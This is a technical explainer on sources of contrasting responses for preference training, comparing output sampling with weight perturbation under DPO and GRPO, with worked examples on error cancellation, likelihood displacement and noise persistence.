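# Weight Perturbation and Output Sampling as Sources of Contrasting Responses for Preference Training

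## How candidate responses are made and compared

Preference training takes place after a language model has learned to predict text. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a person or a program compares them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) to make the better responses more probable. Each response being compared is called a *candidate*. The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

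The candidates must differ so that there is something to judge. Developers usually get different candidates from one unchanged model by choosing randomly among likely next words, which is called *output-space sampling*. They can also add noise to the weights before the model writes (*weight perturbation*), alter the prompt, or collect responses from several models. The choice of method may matter a good deal, because a comparison can act only on what differs between the candidates (the *contrast*), and a mistake that every candidate makes cancels out. It therefore matters which differences each method produces and whether a model can learn what it needs from them.

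### From scores to text

A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $T$ for a positive number, the *temperature*, the probability of $v$ is

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

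where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A sampler draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the longer text. Appending a token involves no chance, so in ordinary training all the randomness sits in the draw, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out.

In an invented example, a model is asked how many pencils remain after a school buys 17 boxes of 24 and gives away 50. The answer is 358. The model has written "17 × 24 =" and only three continuations have a non-negligible probability. The correct one, 408, has a logit of 4, while 398 has a logit of 2 and 418 has a logit of 1. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At temperature 2, the distribution is flatter, at about 63%, 23% and 14%. At temperature 0.5, 408 has a probability of about 98%.

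Temperature never changes the order of the three tokens, since it divides every logit by the same number. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, treat this as the main limit of temperature. If 398 had the highest logit, a higher temperature would make 408 appear more often, but 398 would remain the most likely token at every setting.

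*Greedy decoding*, the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches zero, always picks the token with the highest logit. A model then gives the same response to a given prompt every time, apart from the effects of small numerical differences between runs, so greedy decoding can't supply different candidates unless something else varies.

*Top-p* or nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, after rescaling those probabilities to sum to one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after finding that GPT-2, an early language model, fell into repetitive loops when they searched for its most probable text and became incoherent when they sampled from the full distribution. They attributed the incoherence to an unreliable tail of tens of thousands of tokens,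 each improbable but together drawn often enough to damage the text. In the pencil example with $p = 0.9$ and temperature 1, the set is 408 and 398, with new probabilities of 88% and 12%. No candidate can then contain 418 at that point, so the cut also removes a possible contrast.

### Preference pairs

A *preference pair* consists of two candidates for one prompt, one with the label "chosen" and the other with the label "rejected". The labels may come from a person, from a reward model (a separate network that learns to predict human judgements), or from another language model acting as judge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), first measures how far the log-probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has moved from its value under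 a fixed reference model:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss that DPO minimises then compares this movement for the two responses in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the pairs in the dataset. The policy with weights $\theta$ gives a response the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss measures how the policy has changed relative to the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that is normally a copy of the policy from before this training. The logistic function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective behind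 the loss penalizes moving away from the reference model, so a larger $\beta$ corresponds to a policy that stays closer to it.

Suppose the chosen response to the pencil question is "17 × 24 = 408. 408 − 50 = 358" and the rejected one is "17 × 24 = 398. 398 − 50 = 348". Before training, the policy and reference agree, so $\Delta$ is zero for both responses and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training then raises the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 1, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ becomes $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.55. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and Rafailov and colleagues show that this effect is stronger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

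The loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which a judge prefers the first of two responses with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the first and second responses. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. It also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

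### Scored groups

Other methods give each candidate a numerical score. In mathematics and programming, the score often comes from an automatic check, such as 1 if the final answer matches a known solution and 0 otherwise. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most experiments with weight noise in language models use RLVR, which differs from training on preference labels in ways that affect how well their results apply to preference training.

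The common algorithm here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt it takes a group of $G$ candidates with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and computes for each an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four responses to the pencil question score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. (Code that divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ in the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5.) Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens with negative ones, and it clips the change to limit how far one batch can move the policy.

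Some versions leave out the division. *Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) uses $r_i$ minus the mean, which gives 0.75 and −0.25 in the example. Jung argues that dividing by the standard deviation biases the gradient and gives too much weight to prompts whose rewards vary little. In both versions, a response's value is relative to the other responses to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than older algorithms.

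If all four responses score 0, or all four score 1, every advantage is zero. This is a *zero-advantage group*, and the policy learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt. The responses may still differ. Four wrong answers may each go wrong in a different place, but a checker that tests only the final number will score them the same. A human judge could rank them, perhaps preferring the one with a slip in the last subtraction to the one that added 17 and 24. A source of variety that leaves every advantage at zero under a correctness check could therefore still produce useful preference pairs.

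One measure of whether sampling reaches a correct answer at all is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it: generate $n$ responses, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible $k$-sized selections that contain no correct response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an example with 50 correct responses out of 200. Pass@1 is then 0.25, and pass@10 comes to about 0.95. (The guide prints 0.94, which is what the simpler formula $1 - 0.75^{10}$ gives; that shortcut runs consistently low.)

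Pass@k is relevant to GRPO because it measures how likely a group is to contain at least one correct response. If each response to the pencil question independently has a 25% chance of being right, a group of four is entirely wrong 32% of the time, and a group of sixteen 1% of the time. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) makes the related point that responses which follow different solution paths can raise the chance of a mixed group. But pass@k doesn't distinguish mixed groups from entirely correct ones, so four correct responses count as a success under pass@4 even though they form a zero-advantage group.

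### Where the differences come from

Candidate responses can differ because of the choice of tokens, the weights, the prompt or other input, or the choice of model. For the pencil question, the table gives an invented candidate from each source.

| Where variation enters | What changes | A possible candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (greedy decoding) | Nothing | 17 × 24 = 408. 408 − 50 = 358. |
| Token choice | The random draw | 17 × 24 = 398. 398 − 50 = 348. |
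| Weights | Small noise in the parameters | 17 × 25 = 425, and 425 − 17 = 408. 408 − 50 = 358. |
| Prompt | An added request to estimate first | Roughly 20 × 20 = 400. Exactly 408, less 50, is 358. |
| Model | A different model answers | There are 17 × 24 = 408 pencils, so 408 remain. |

You can't tell from a candidate's text alone whether it came from weight perturbation or output sampling. The softmax gives every token some probability, so unless the distribution is truncated, sampling from the unchanged model could in principle produce any response that a perturbed model could. The two methods differ in which responses they make likely and which ones tend to appear together.

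Noise in the weights takes several forms. The simplest is Gaussian: Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, replace the weights $\theta$ with

$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

so that every weight moves by a small independent random amount whose typical size is $\sigma$ (here a noise scale, unrelated to the logistic function in DPO). They keep the same noise for a whole response, where token sampling makes a fresh draw at every step. The noise alters the logits themselves and can therefore reorder them. The logits 4 and 2 for 408 and 398 might become 2.9 and 3.1, and then even greedy decoding would write 398.

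Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units, which amounts to a structured change in its effective weights. Jung uses it for a model that does its intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of words. The model samples no tokens during this reasoning, so without dropout, repeated attempts at one prompt would all reason the same way. Switching off a different random set of units for each candidate makes the reasoning vary.

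Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory. It also perturbs them, because each weight moves to the nearest value the format can hold. *QeRL* (2025) reports that this rounding flattens the token distribution much as a higher temperature would. Because rounding is deterministic, all the candidates for a prompt come from the same slightly altered model, so *QeRL* adds random noise on top of the rounding.

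Changing the prompt or the model does not alter the policy's weights. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts that asked for one answer, for two, or for as many as possible, and found that the best choice of model under one prompt could do worse than a simple baseline under another, so the effects of prompt and model interact. *DCRM* (2025), which sorts preference datasets by the origin of their responses, notes that earlier DPO work paired the outputs of two different models or two different people, and that some datasets simply label the stronger model's response as chosen.

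A model with noisy weights normally also samples its tokens at random, so both sources can contribute to the differences between candidates. In one set-up that Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested, a single noisy copy generates all the candidates in a batch, so the differences within a group come only from token sampling. In another, four noisy copies generate four candidates each, so the group of sixteen also contains differences between copies.

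### On-policy and off-policy candidates

A candidate is *on-policy* if the current policy generated it and *off-policy* if it came from anything else, such as an older version of the model, a noisy copy, another model or a person. Some papers use "on-policy" more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts responses from a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier state of the model) as on-policy. Yang and colleagues call GRPO on-policy even when it takes several optimisation steps on one batch, which move the policy slightly away from the version that generated the responses.

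GRPO's gradient estimate assumes that responses occur about as often as the policy would produce them. When another generator produces the responses, the usual remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each contribution by the ratio of the policy's probability to the generator's. If a noisy copy gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.2, that token's contribution is halved. When the two distributions are far apart, the ratios can become so large that a few tokens dominate the update, so Bai and colleagues cap the ratios.

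DPO is more permissive because its loss can be computed for any pair of responses, whoever wrote them. In the original method, the reference model generates the pairs. Online versions generate new candidates during training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for example, describes a loop in which the current policy writes several responses per prompt, the developer forms pairs from them, and a language model labels each pair. DPO can still have problems when the reference model's distribution differs from the one that produced the data. If a dataset's original generator is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, to reduce this difference.

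## Which errors a comparison can correct

A preference label records that one response is better than another, but not what makes it better. The training update therefore acts on all the differences between the two responses, including those that didn't matter to the judge. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model of training to show that mistakes shared by both responses cancel in DPO. The simplification also makes it fairly easy to see where the argument stops holding.

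### What cancels between two responses

The model describes each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$. You can think of each number as recording how far the response has some property, such as a correct method or a particular bug. Training adjusts only a vector $v$, which holds one weight per feature:

$$\pi_v(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(v\cdot\phi(x,y))}{Z_v(x)}$$

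The term $Z_v(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. All the weights start at zero, so the policy initially equals the reference model. A positive weight favours responses with more of the corresponding feature.

The log-probability of a response has then moved from its reference value by $\Delta(y) = v\cdot\phi(x,y) - \log Z_v(x)$. DPO uses only the difference between the two values of $\Delta$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z_v(x)$ cancels and the difference is $v\cdot\delta$, with

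$$\delta = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$$

One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ adds $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,v\cdot\delta)\,\delta$ to $v$. At the start of training the logistic factor is 1/2, so the step is $\tfrac{\eta\beta}{2}\delta$. The factor shrinks as the policy separates the pair, but the step always points along $\delta$. If both responses have the same value for a feature, that entry of $\delta$ is zero, so the step does not change the feature's weight.

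Cai and colleagues illustrate this with the task of returning the largest number in a list, which `max(xs)` does correctly. The first feature is 1 for a program that selects the maximum and −1 for one that selects the minimum. The second is 1 if the program imposes a lower bound of zero, a bug that shows only when every number in the list is negative.

| Program | Output for [−3, −1] | Features | Correct minus this program |
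|---|---|---|---|
| `max(xs)` (correct) | −1 | (1, 0) | |
| `min(xs)` | −3 | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| `max(0, max(xs))` | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |

Rejecting `min(xs)` raises the weight on selecting the maximum. Rejecting `max(0, max(xs))` lowers the weight on the zero bound but doesn't change the weight on selecting the maximum, because both programs in the pair select it.

Suppose both candidates wrongly bound the result at zero, and a judge prefers `max(0, max(xs))` to `max(0, min(xs))`. Their features are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so the difference is (2, 0). The update favours selecting the maximum but does nothing to correct the bound. The policy may well write the buggy `max(0, max(xs))` more often, since it was the chosen response.

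A rejected response can share features with the chosen one and still be useful, depending on what the model most needs to learn. Cai and colleagues measure this usefulness along the direction in which a small update would most improve the expected score on evaluation tasks. They compare how far the first update moves in that direction with a given rejected response and with a comparison response. The average absolute value of this difference over a source's responses is the source's *transfer mass* $a$. The *adverse share* $c$ is the fraction of that mass that comes from negative differences, so the net benefit is $a(1-2c)$. A source with a mass of 10 and an adverse share of 30% has a net benefit of 4, and at an adverse share of 50% the net benefit is zero.

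In the code example, we can score `min(xs)` and the near miss `max(0, max(xs))` relative to a neutral text with features (0, 0). If the model already selects the maximum reliably and loses points only because of the zero bound, the best direction is (0, −1), so the near miss scores 1 and `min(xs)` scores 0. If selecting the maximum is the bigger problem, the best direction might be (0.8, −0.6), so `min(xs)` scores 0.8 and the near miss scores −0.2. The near miss's score is negative because it cancels the push towards selecting the maximum that the chosen program would have given when paired with a neutral text.

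The argument above is a first-order approximation. It treats the features as fixed, but in a real network they are gradients, which measure how strongly a response's log-probability reacts to a small change in each parameter, and they change during training. The improvement Cai and colleagues can guarantee therefore includes a penalty that grows with the square of the total step size, so the guarantee is informative only for small amounts of training. They also can't observe the transfer mass or the adverse share directly.

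More importantly in practice, the cancellation is limited to one pair at a time, while all prompts share the same weights. If the candidates for another prompt differ on the zero bound, that pair lowers the second weight, and the bug becomes less likely on this prompt too. Cai and colleagues found some support for such transfer. Rejected programs moved to unrelated prompts still trained better models than gibberish of the same length. So an error is impossible to correct, to first order, only if no prompt in the dataset has candidates that differ on it or on something the network represents similarly.

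Two responses with the same wrong answer may still differ in ways worth learning. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DPO on mathematics problems, using pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers were each either correct or incorrect. The starting model, Nemotron-8B, scored about 71.1%, and the models trained on the four combinations scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct to incorrect answers worked best. Preferring one incorrect answer to another worked worst but still beat the starting model, and the paper concludes that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. However, preferring an incorrect answer to a correct one also helped. If the model were mainly learning from differences in quality, those pairs should probably have done harm, so part of these small gains may have come from something other than the contrast.

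### How often a group contains a contrast

The same cancellation occurs in GRPO with a correctness check. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if $k$ of $G$ candidates are correct, the first update from that group, leaving aside clipping and any penalty for moving away from the reference model, is exactly

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

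Here $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct candidates and $\bar s_-$ is the average over the incorrect ones. Anything the two averages share cancels. The factor in front is zero when the candidates are all correct or all incorrect, and it reaches its maximum, 0.5, when they are evenly split. With one correct candidate in eight, it is 0.33, about two-thirds of the maximum.

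If each candidate is wrong independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

since $p^G$ is the chance that all are wrong and $(1-p)^G$ the chance that all are right.

| Chance that a candidate is wrong | Mixed groups, $G=8$ | Mixed groups, $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47% |
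| 99.9% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

At an error rate of 90%, a modest amount of extra sampling is enough, since 29 candidates give a 95% chance of a mixed group (one with both correct and incorrect responses). At an error rate of 99.9%, the same chance requires about 3,000 candidates. *DRIFT* (2026) classifies a problem as medium difficulty if at least 80% of its groups would be mixed, which for groups of eight means an error rate between about 18% and 82%.

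The rate $p$ applies to a single prompt, so its average over a dataset can be misleading. A model that is always right on half the prompts and always wrong on the other half has an average error rate of 50% and no mixed groups. Bay and Yearick estimate from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

The formula also assumes independent candidates, as *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) states. Separate samples from one unchanged model meet this condition, but samples from a few noisy copies generally don't, because candidates from the same copy share its noise. Suppose four noisy copies generate four candidates each, and each copy is either always right or always wrong on the prompt. The sixteen candidates are then no more likely to form a mixed group than four candidates, one from each copy.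 In that case, weight noise can be worthwhile only if it makes some copies much more likely to be right than the original model.

A judge who has to choose between two responses always produces a preference label, even when both contain the same error. The label then reflects some other difference, perhaps tone or layout, and training does not correct the error. With a correctness check, a developer can count the groups in which every response received the same score and so had zero advantage, but preference training may give no comparable sign of a shared error.

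### Slips and systematic errors

A model's error rate measures how often it makes a mistake, but not what would prevent the mistake. When choosing a source of candidate responses, it helps to distinguish three kinds of error: occasional slips, systematic errors that a small change to the model removes, and systematic errors that remain after such changes.

The model in the pencil example makes a slip when it writes 398 for 17 × 24, which it does with a probability of 11%. The unchanged model produces both the right and the wrong answer, so output-space sampling supplies the contrast given enough candidates.

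Suppose instead that the model almost always adds the 50 pencils that the school gave away, but would subtract them if its weights or the wording of the question were slightly different. Resampling mostly repeats the mistake. To get contrasting responses, the method of generating candidates has to change the model's probabilities, and each comparison has to include responses produced under different changes.

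The size of the change needed depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a single token decides the answer, and the wrong token has a probability of 99.9% and the right one 0.1%. Their logits differ by about 6.9, and noise would have to close that whole gap for greedy decoding to switch to the right token. Closing half of it would raise the right token's probability to about 3%, and a group of eight sampled responses would then contain both right and wrong answers 22% of the time instead of 0.8%. Noise can therefore help even if the wrong token remains more likely, although a random change is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it.

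Some systematic errors reflect missing knowledge. If the school buys two gross of pencils and the model treats a gross as 100 instead of 144, small random changes to the weights are unlikely to produce the right number. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as another model, a person, or a prompt that includes the definition. The judge also has to know that a gross is 144, since one who thinks it is 100 would reject the correct answer.

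*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) provides some evidence on how persistent errors are when one model is resampled. It calls an error *self-consistent* if the greedy response is wrong and fifteen samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as that response. This is a somewhat loose test of a systematic error, because an answer with a probability of 90% would fill all fifteen samples about one time in five, and sampling at temperature 0.5 misses alternatives that would appear at temperature 1.

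In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often two independently sampled wrong answers to the same problem agree. The experiments used two Qwen3 models, each with its reasoning mode on and off, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter model's wrong answers agreed 49% of the time with reasoning on and 30% with it off. Agreement was higher with reasoning on in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. When the comparison was limited to problems on which both modes made errors, agreement was still higher in all nine combinations that had enough such problems.

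Reasoning also made the models more accurate, but their remaining errors were more alike. Two wrong candidates in a comparison are therefore less likely to differ if they come from a reasoning model. However, Althoubi studied majority voting, not training, and neither paper changed the models' weights, so their results can't show how many of the persistent errors a small perturbation would remove.

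### Contrasts that mislead

A contrast can also push the model the wrong way. The simplest cause is a faulty checker. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) considers one that reverses each verdict independently 10% of the time. Among groups of eight correct responses, 57% would then appear to mix correct and incorrect ones. If the checker wrongly fails one of the eight, GRPO penalises that correct response with an advantage of −2.47 and gives the others 0.35 each.

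The more common problem with preference pairs is that the responses differ in many ways unrelated to quality. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tried to reduce these differences. They sampled a response from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and asked a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, to improve it with as few changes as possible. The original became the rejected response and the revision the chosen one. For comparison, they made pairs in which GPT-4-turbo wrote an answer from scratch, and others in which it only judged between two samples from Llama.

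They trained on each set with DPO and with APO-zero, their own objective, which explicitly raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. The table shows the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, averaged over 18 checkpoints.

| How the pair arises | Shared tokens | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama response, minimal revision chosen | 43% | −1.7 points | +2.9 points |
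| Two Llama responses, judge chooses | 39% | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama response, separate GPT-4-turbo answer chosen | 24% | −6.9 | −2.7 |

The first and last rows are the cleanest comparison because GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response in both. Minimal revision scored more than 5 points higher under either objective, which is good evidence that uncontrolled differences can hurt performance. The evidence that revisions work better than two samples from the same model is weaker. Revisions scored higher with APO-zero but lower with DPO, and on a later version of the benchmark the two were about equal with DPO.

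Two samples from one model also shared nearly as many tokens as an answer and its revision did, so output sampling avoids many of the irrelevant differences between separate writers. Small weight noise presumably keeps much of this advantage, though D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test it.

Irrelevant differences do the most harm when they line up with the labels. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider datasets in which one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one. If a stylistic feature appears in a fraction $p_c$ of the first model's responses and $p_r$ of the second's, a guess based on that feature alone matches the label with probability

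$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, guessing which model wrote a response from whether it has bullet points is right 75% of the time, and more data doesn't improve that. The same would apply if the unchanged policy always supplied the chosen responses and a noisy copy always supplied the rejected ones. The policy could then learn to avoid the side effects of the noise instead of the errors.

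### When the two responses are too alike

The best pair is not necessarily the one that is as similar as possible apart from the error, because DPO rewards only a larger gap between the two responses' log-probabilities and doesn't specify where either should end up. In the earlier pencil example, the chosen response's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected one's fell by 1, but the loss would have been the same if they had fallen by 2 and 5 respectively. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that pushing the rejected response's probability to zero minimises the loss whatever non-zero probability the chosen one has.

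Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the probability of chosen responses during such training *likelihood displacement*. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain how it arises. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, they change by approximately

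$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx C\,(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx C\,(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2)$$

where $C$ is positive. Each change depends on the other response through the product $g_w\cdot g_l$, a coupling that Yuan and colleagues call *gradient entanglement*. If the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the product is 5, the chosen response changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. The gap grows as intended, and both become less likely.

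Shared features cancel completely only if both responses have them to the same degree. If the rejected response has more of a shared feature, training still pushes against that feature to some extent, which also lowers the probability of the chosen response.

Yuan and colleagues also looked at where in the chosen response the probability falls. For two responses that differ by one word in the middle, their simplified analysis predicts that the probability stays the same for the words before it, rises for the chosen word, and falls for the identical words after it. They trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen response became more likely. When both continued with the word "sentiment", the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the identical ending was longer.

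Shared wording is not a reliable warning sign in ordinary preference data, though. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers attribute displacement to similar pairs but measure similarity in different ways. Razin and colleagues compared some of these measures by training on subsets of 512 pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. A score based on the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes logits, ranked the subsets correctly. The score multiplies the summed hidden states of the two responses and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum, much as in the formula above. A minimal revision therefore doesn't necessarily create a risky pair, but a developer can't tell from the text alone whether it does. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*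 (2026) adds that a few tokens with very large drops seem to cause a significant part of the displacement.

Displacement is often harmless because the probability moves to responses that are just as good, but the probability can also move to the opposite of what the developer wanted. When Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer "No" over "Never" as the answer to a single prompt, the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply.

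The same problem occurred in a realistic setting with output-space sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated two responses to each unsafe request in a set, and the labels favoured refusals. The model already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of the prompts both candidates were refusals and a reward model selected the better one. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rate. Low scores were more common for pairs with one refusal and one harmful response, where the contrast matched the goal of teaching the model to refuse.

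Displacement could in principle correct a shared error by accident, since it lowers the probability of both responses containing the error. Razin and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this. When they ran DPO separately on the pairs in which neither response refused, the chosen responses became less likely, but the refusal rate fell here too, so the lost probability did not go to refusals.

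## Noise redrawn at each token and noise held for a whole response

Some systematic errors affect a single token, but others recur throughout a response, such as the wrong spelling convention in every paragraph or the wrong sign in every line of a calculation. To produce a candidate without such a recurring error, the noise has to push the model in the same direction everywhere the error would occur. How likely this is depends on the noise's *persistence*, meaning how long it stays the same.

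Suppose a response has $L$ tokens, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise that acts when the model chooses token $t$. *Redrawn noise* consists of independent draws $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_L$ from one distribution. *Held noise* is a single draw, so $\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon_2 = \dots = \varepsilon_L$. Intermediate cases include noise that changes every hundred tokens or drifts slowly.

Persistence is separate from the place where the noise enters. Noise on the output and noise in the weights can each be redrawn or held:

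| | Redrawn at each token | Held for a response |
|---|---|---|
| **On the output** | Ordinary temperature sampling | One fixed change to the logits |
| **In the weights** | New weight noise before every token | One noisy copy writes the whole response |

Comparisons between output sampling and weight perturbation usually set output noise redrawn at each token against weight noise held for a whole response, so they change both where the noise is applied and how long it persists. Bai and colleagues, for example, argue that token noise accumulates over a long chain of reasoning and makes it less coherent, while a perturbed model reasons more consistently. Their argument depends on how long the noise persists, so it would apply equally to output noise held for a whole response.

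### Temperature sampling as redrawn noise

A sampler normally draws a token from the softmax probabilities. The *Gumbel-max trick* samples from the same distribution by adding noise to the scores and taking the largest. For each token $v$, it draws $U_v$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the noise $g_v = -\log(-\log U_v)$, which follows the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. It then picks the token with the highest $z_v/T + g_v$. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) traces the trick to work by Luce in 1959 and Yellott in 1977.

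*Spatially Structured Regression for Non-conformable Spaces* (2024), a paper on cancer data, has a short derivation in its appendix. Write $\gamma_v = z_v/T$ and suppose that token $j$ has the noisy score $x$. Another token $i$ scores below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{\gamma_i - x})$. Multiplying these probabilities over all the other tokens and averaging over the possible values of $x$ gives

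$$P(j\text{ is largest}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\gamma_j - x}\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_i e^{\gamma_i}\Big)\,dx = \frac{e^{\gamma_j}}{\sum_i e^{\gamma_i}}$$

which is the softmax probability of $j$.

Multiplying every noisy score by $T$ doesn't change which one is largest, so the sampler in effect picks the token with the highest $z_v + T g_v$. Temperature is therefore the scale of the noise, as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) notes. The standard deviation of $g_v$ is about 1.28, so sampling at temperature 1 is equivalent to adding noise of that size to every logit, and temperature 2 doubles the noise.

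Whenever the sampler picks a token other than the most likely one, Gumbel noise has reordered the scores for that draw. This qualifies the argument by Venkatkrishna and colleagues that temperature can't reorder tokens. The reordering lasts for only one token because the sampler draws new noise for the next. A reordering caused by weight noise can last for the whole response if the noise is held fixed.

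### Ten choices in one response

In an invented example, a prompt asks for British spelling, and the response contains ten words such as "colour" and "favour". At each one, the model chooses between "or" and "our", and the logit of "or" is higher by 2. We assume for now that this gap doesn't depend on how the model spelled the earlier words.

At temperature 1, the probability of "our" is $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 11.9%. The chance of choosing it ten times in a row is $0.119^{10}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-10}$. At temperature 2, the probability of choosing it once rises to 26.9%, and the chance of choosing it all ten times rises to about $2 \times 10^{-6}$. But the higher temperature also adds noise to every other choice in the response.

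Now suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the two logits, keep the same noise for the whole response, and decode greedily. The difference between the two noise values has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so it exceeds the gap of 2 about 8% of the time. If this happens at the first word, it happens at all ten, so about 8% of responses have every spelling right.

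| Noise added to the two logits | Redrawn at each word | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (sampling at temperature 1) | $6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 12% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | $9 \times 10^{-12}$ | 8% |

The improvement comes entirely from holding the same noise for the whole response. The Gaussian noise is smaller than the noise in ordinary sampling, and would do worse than ordinary sampling if it were redrawn at each word. The improvement doesn't require changing the weights, since the example only shifts two logits. It also depends on the number of choices. For a single word, ordinary sampling gives the right spelling 12% of the time, while the held Gaussian noise gives it 8% of the time.

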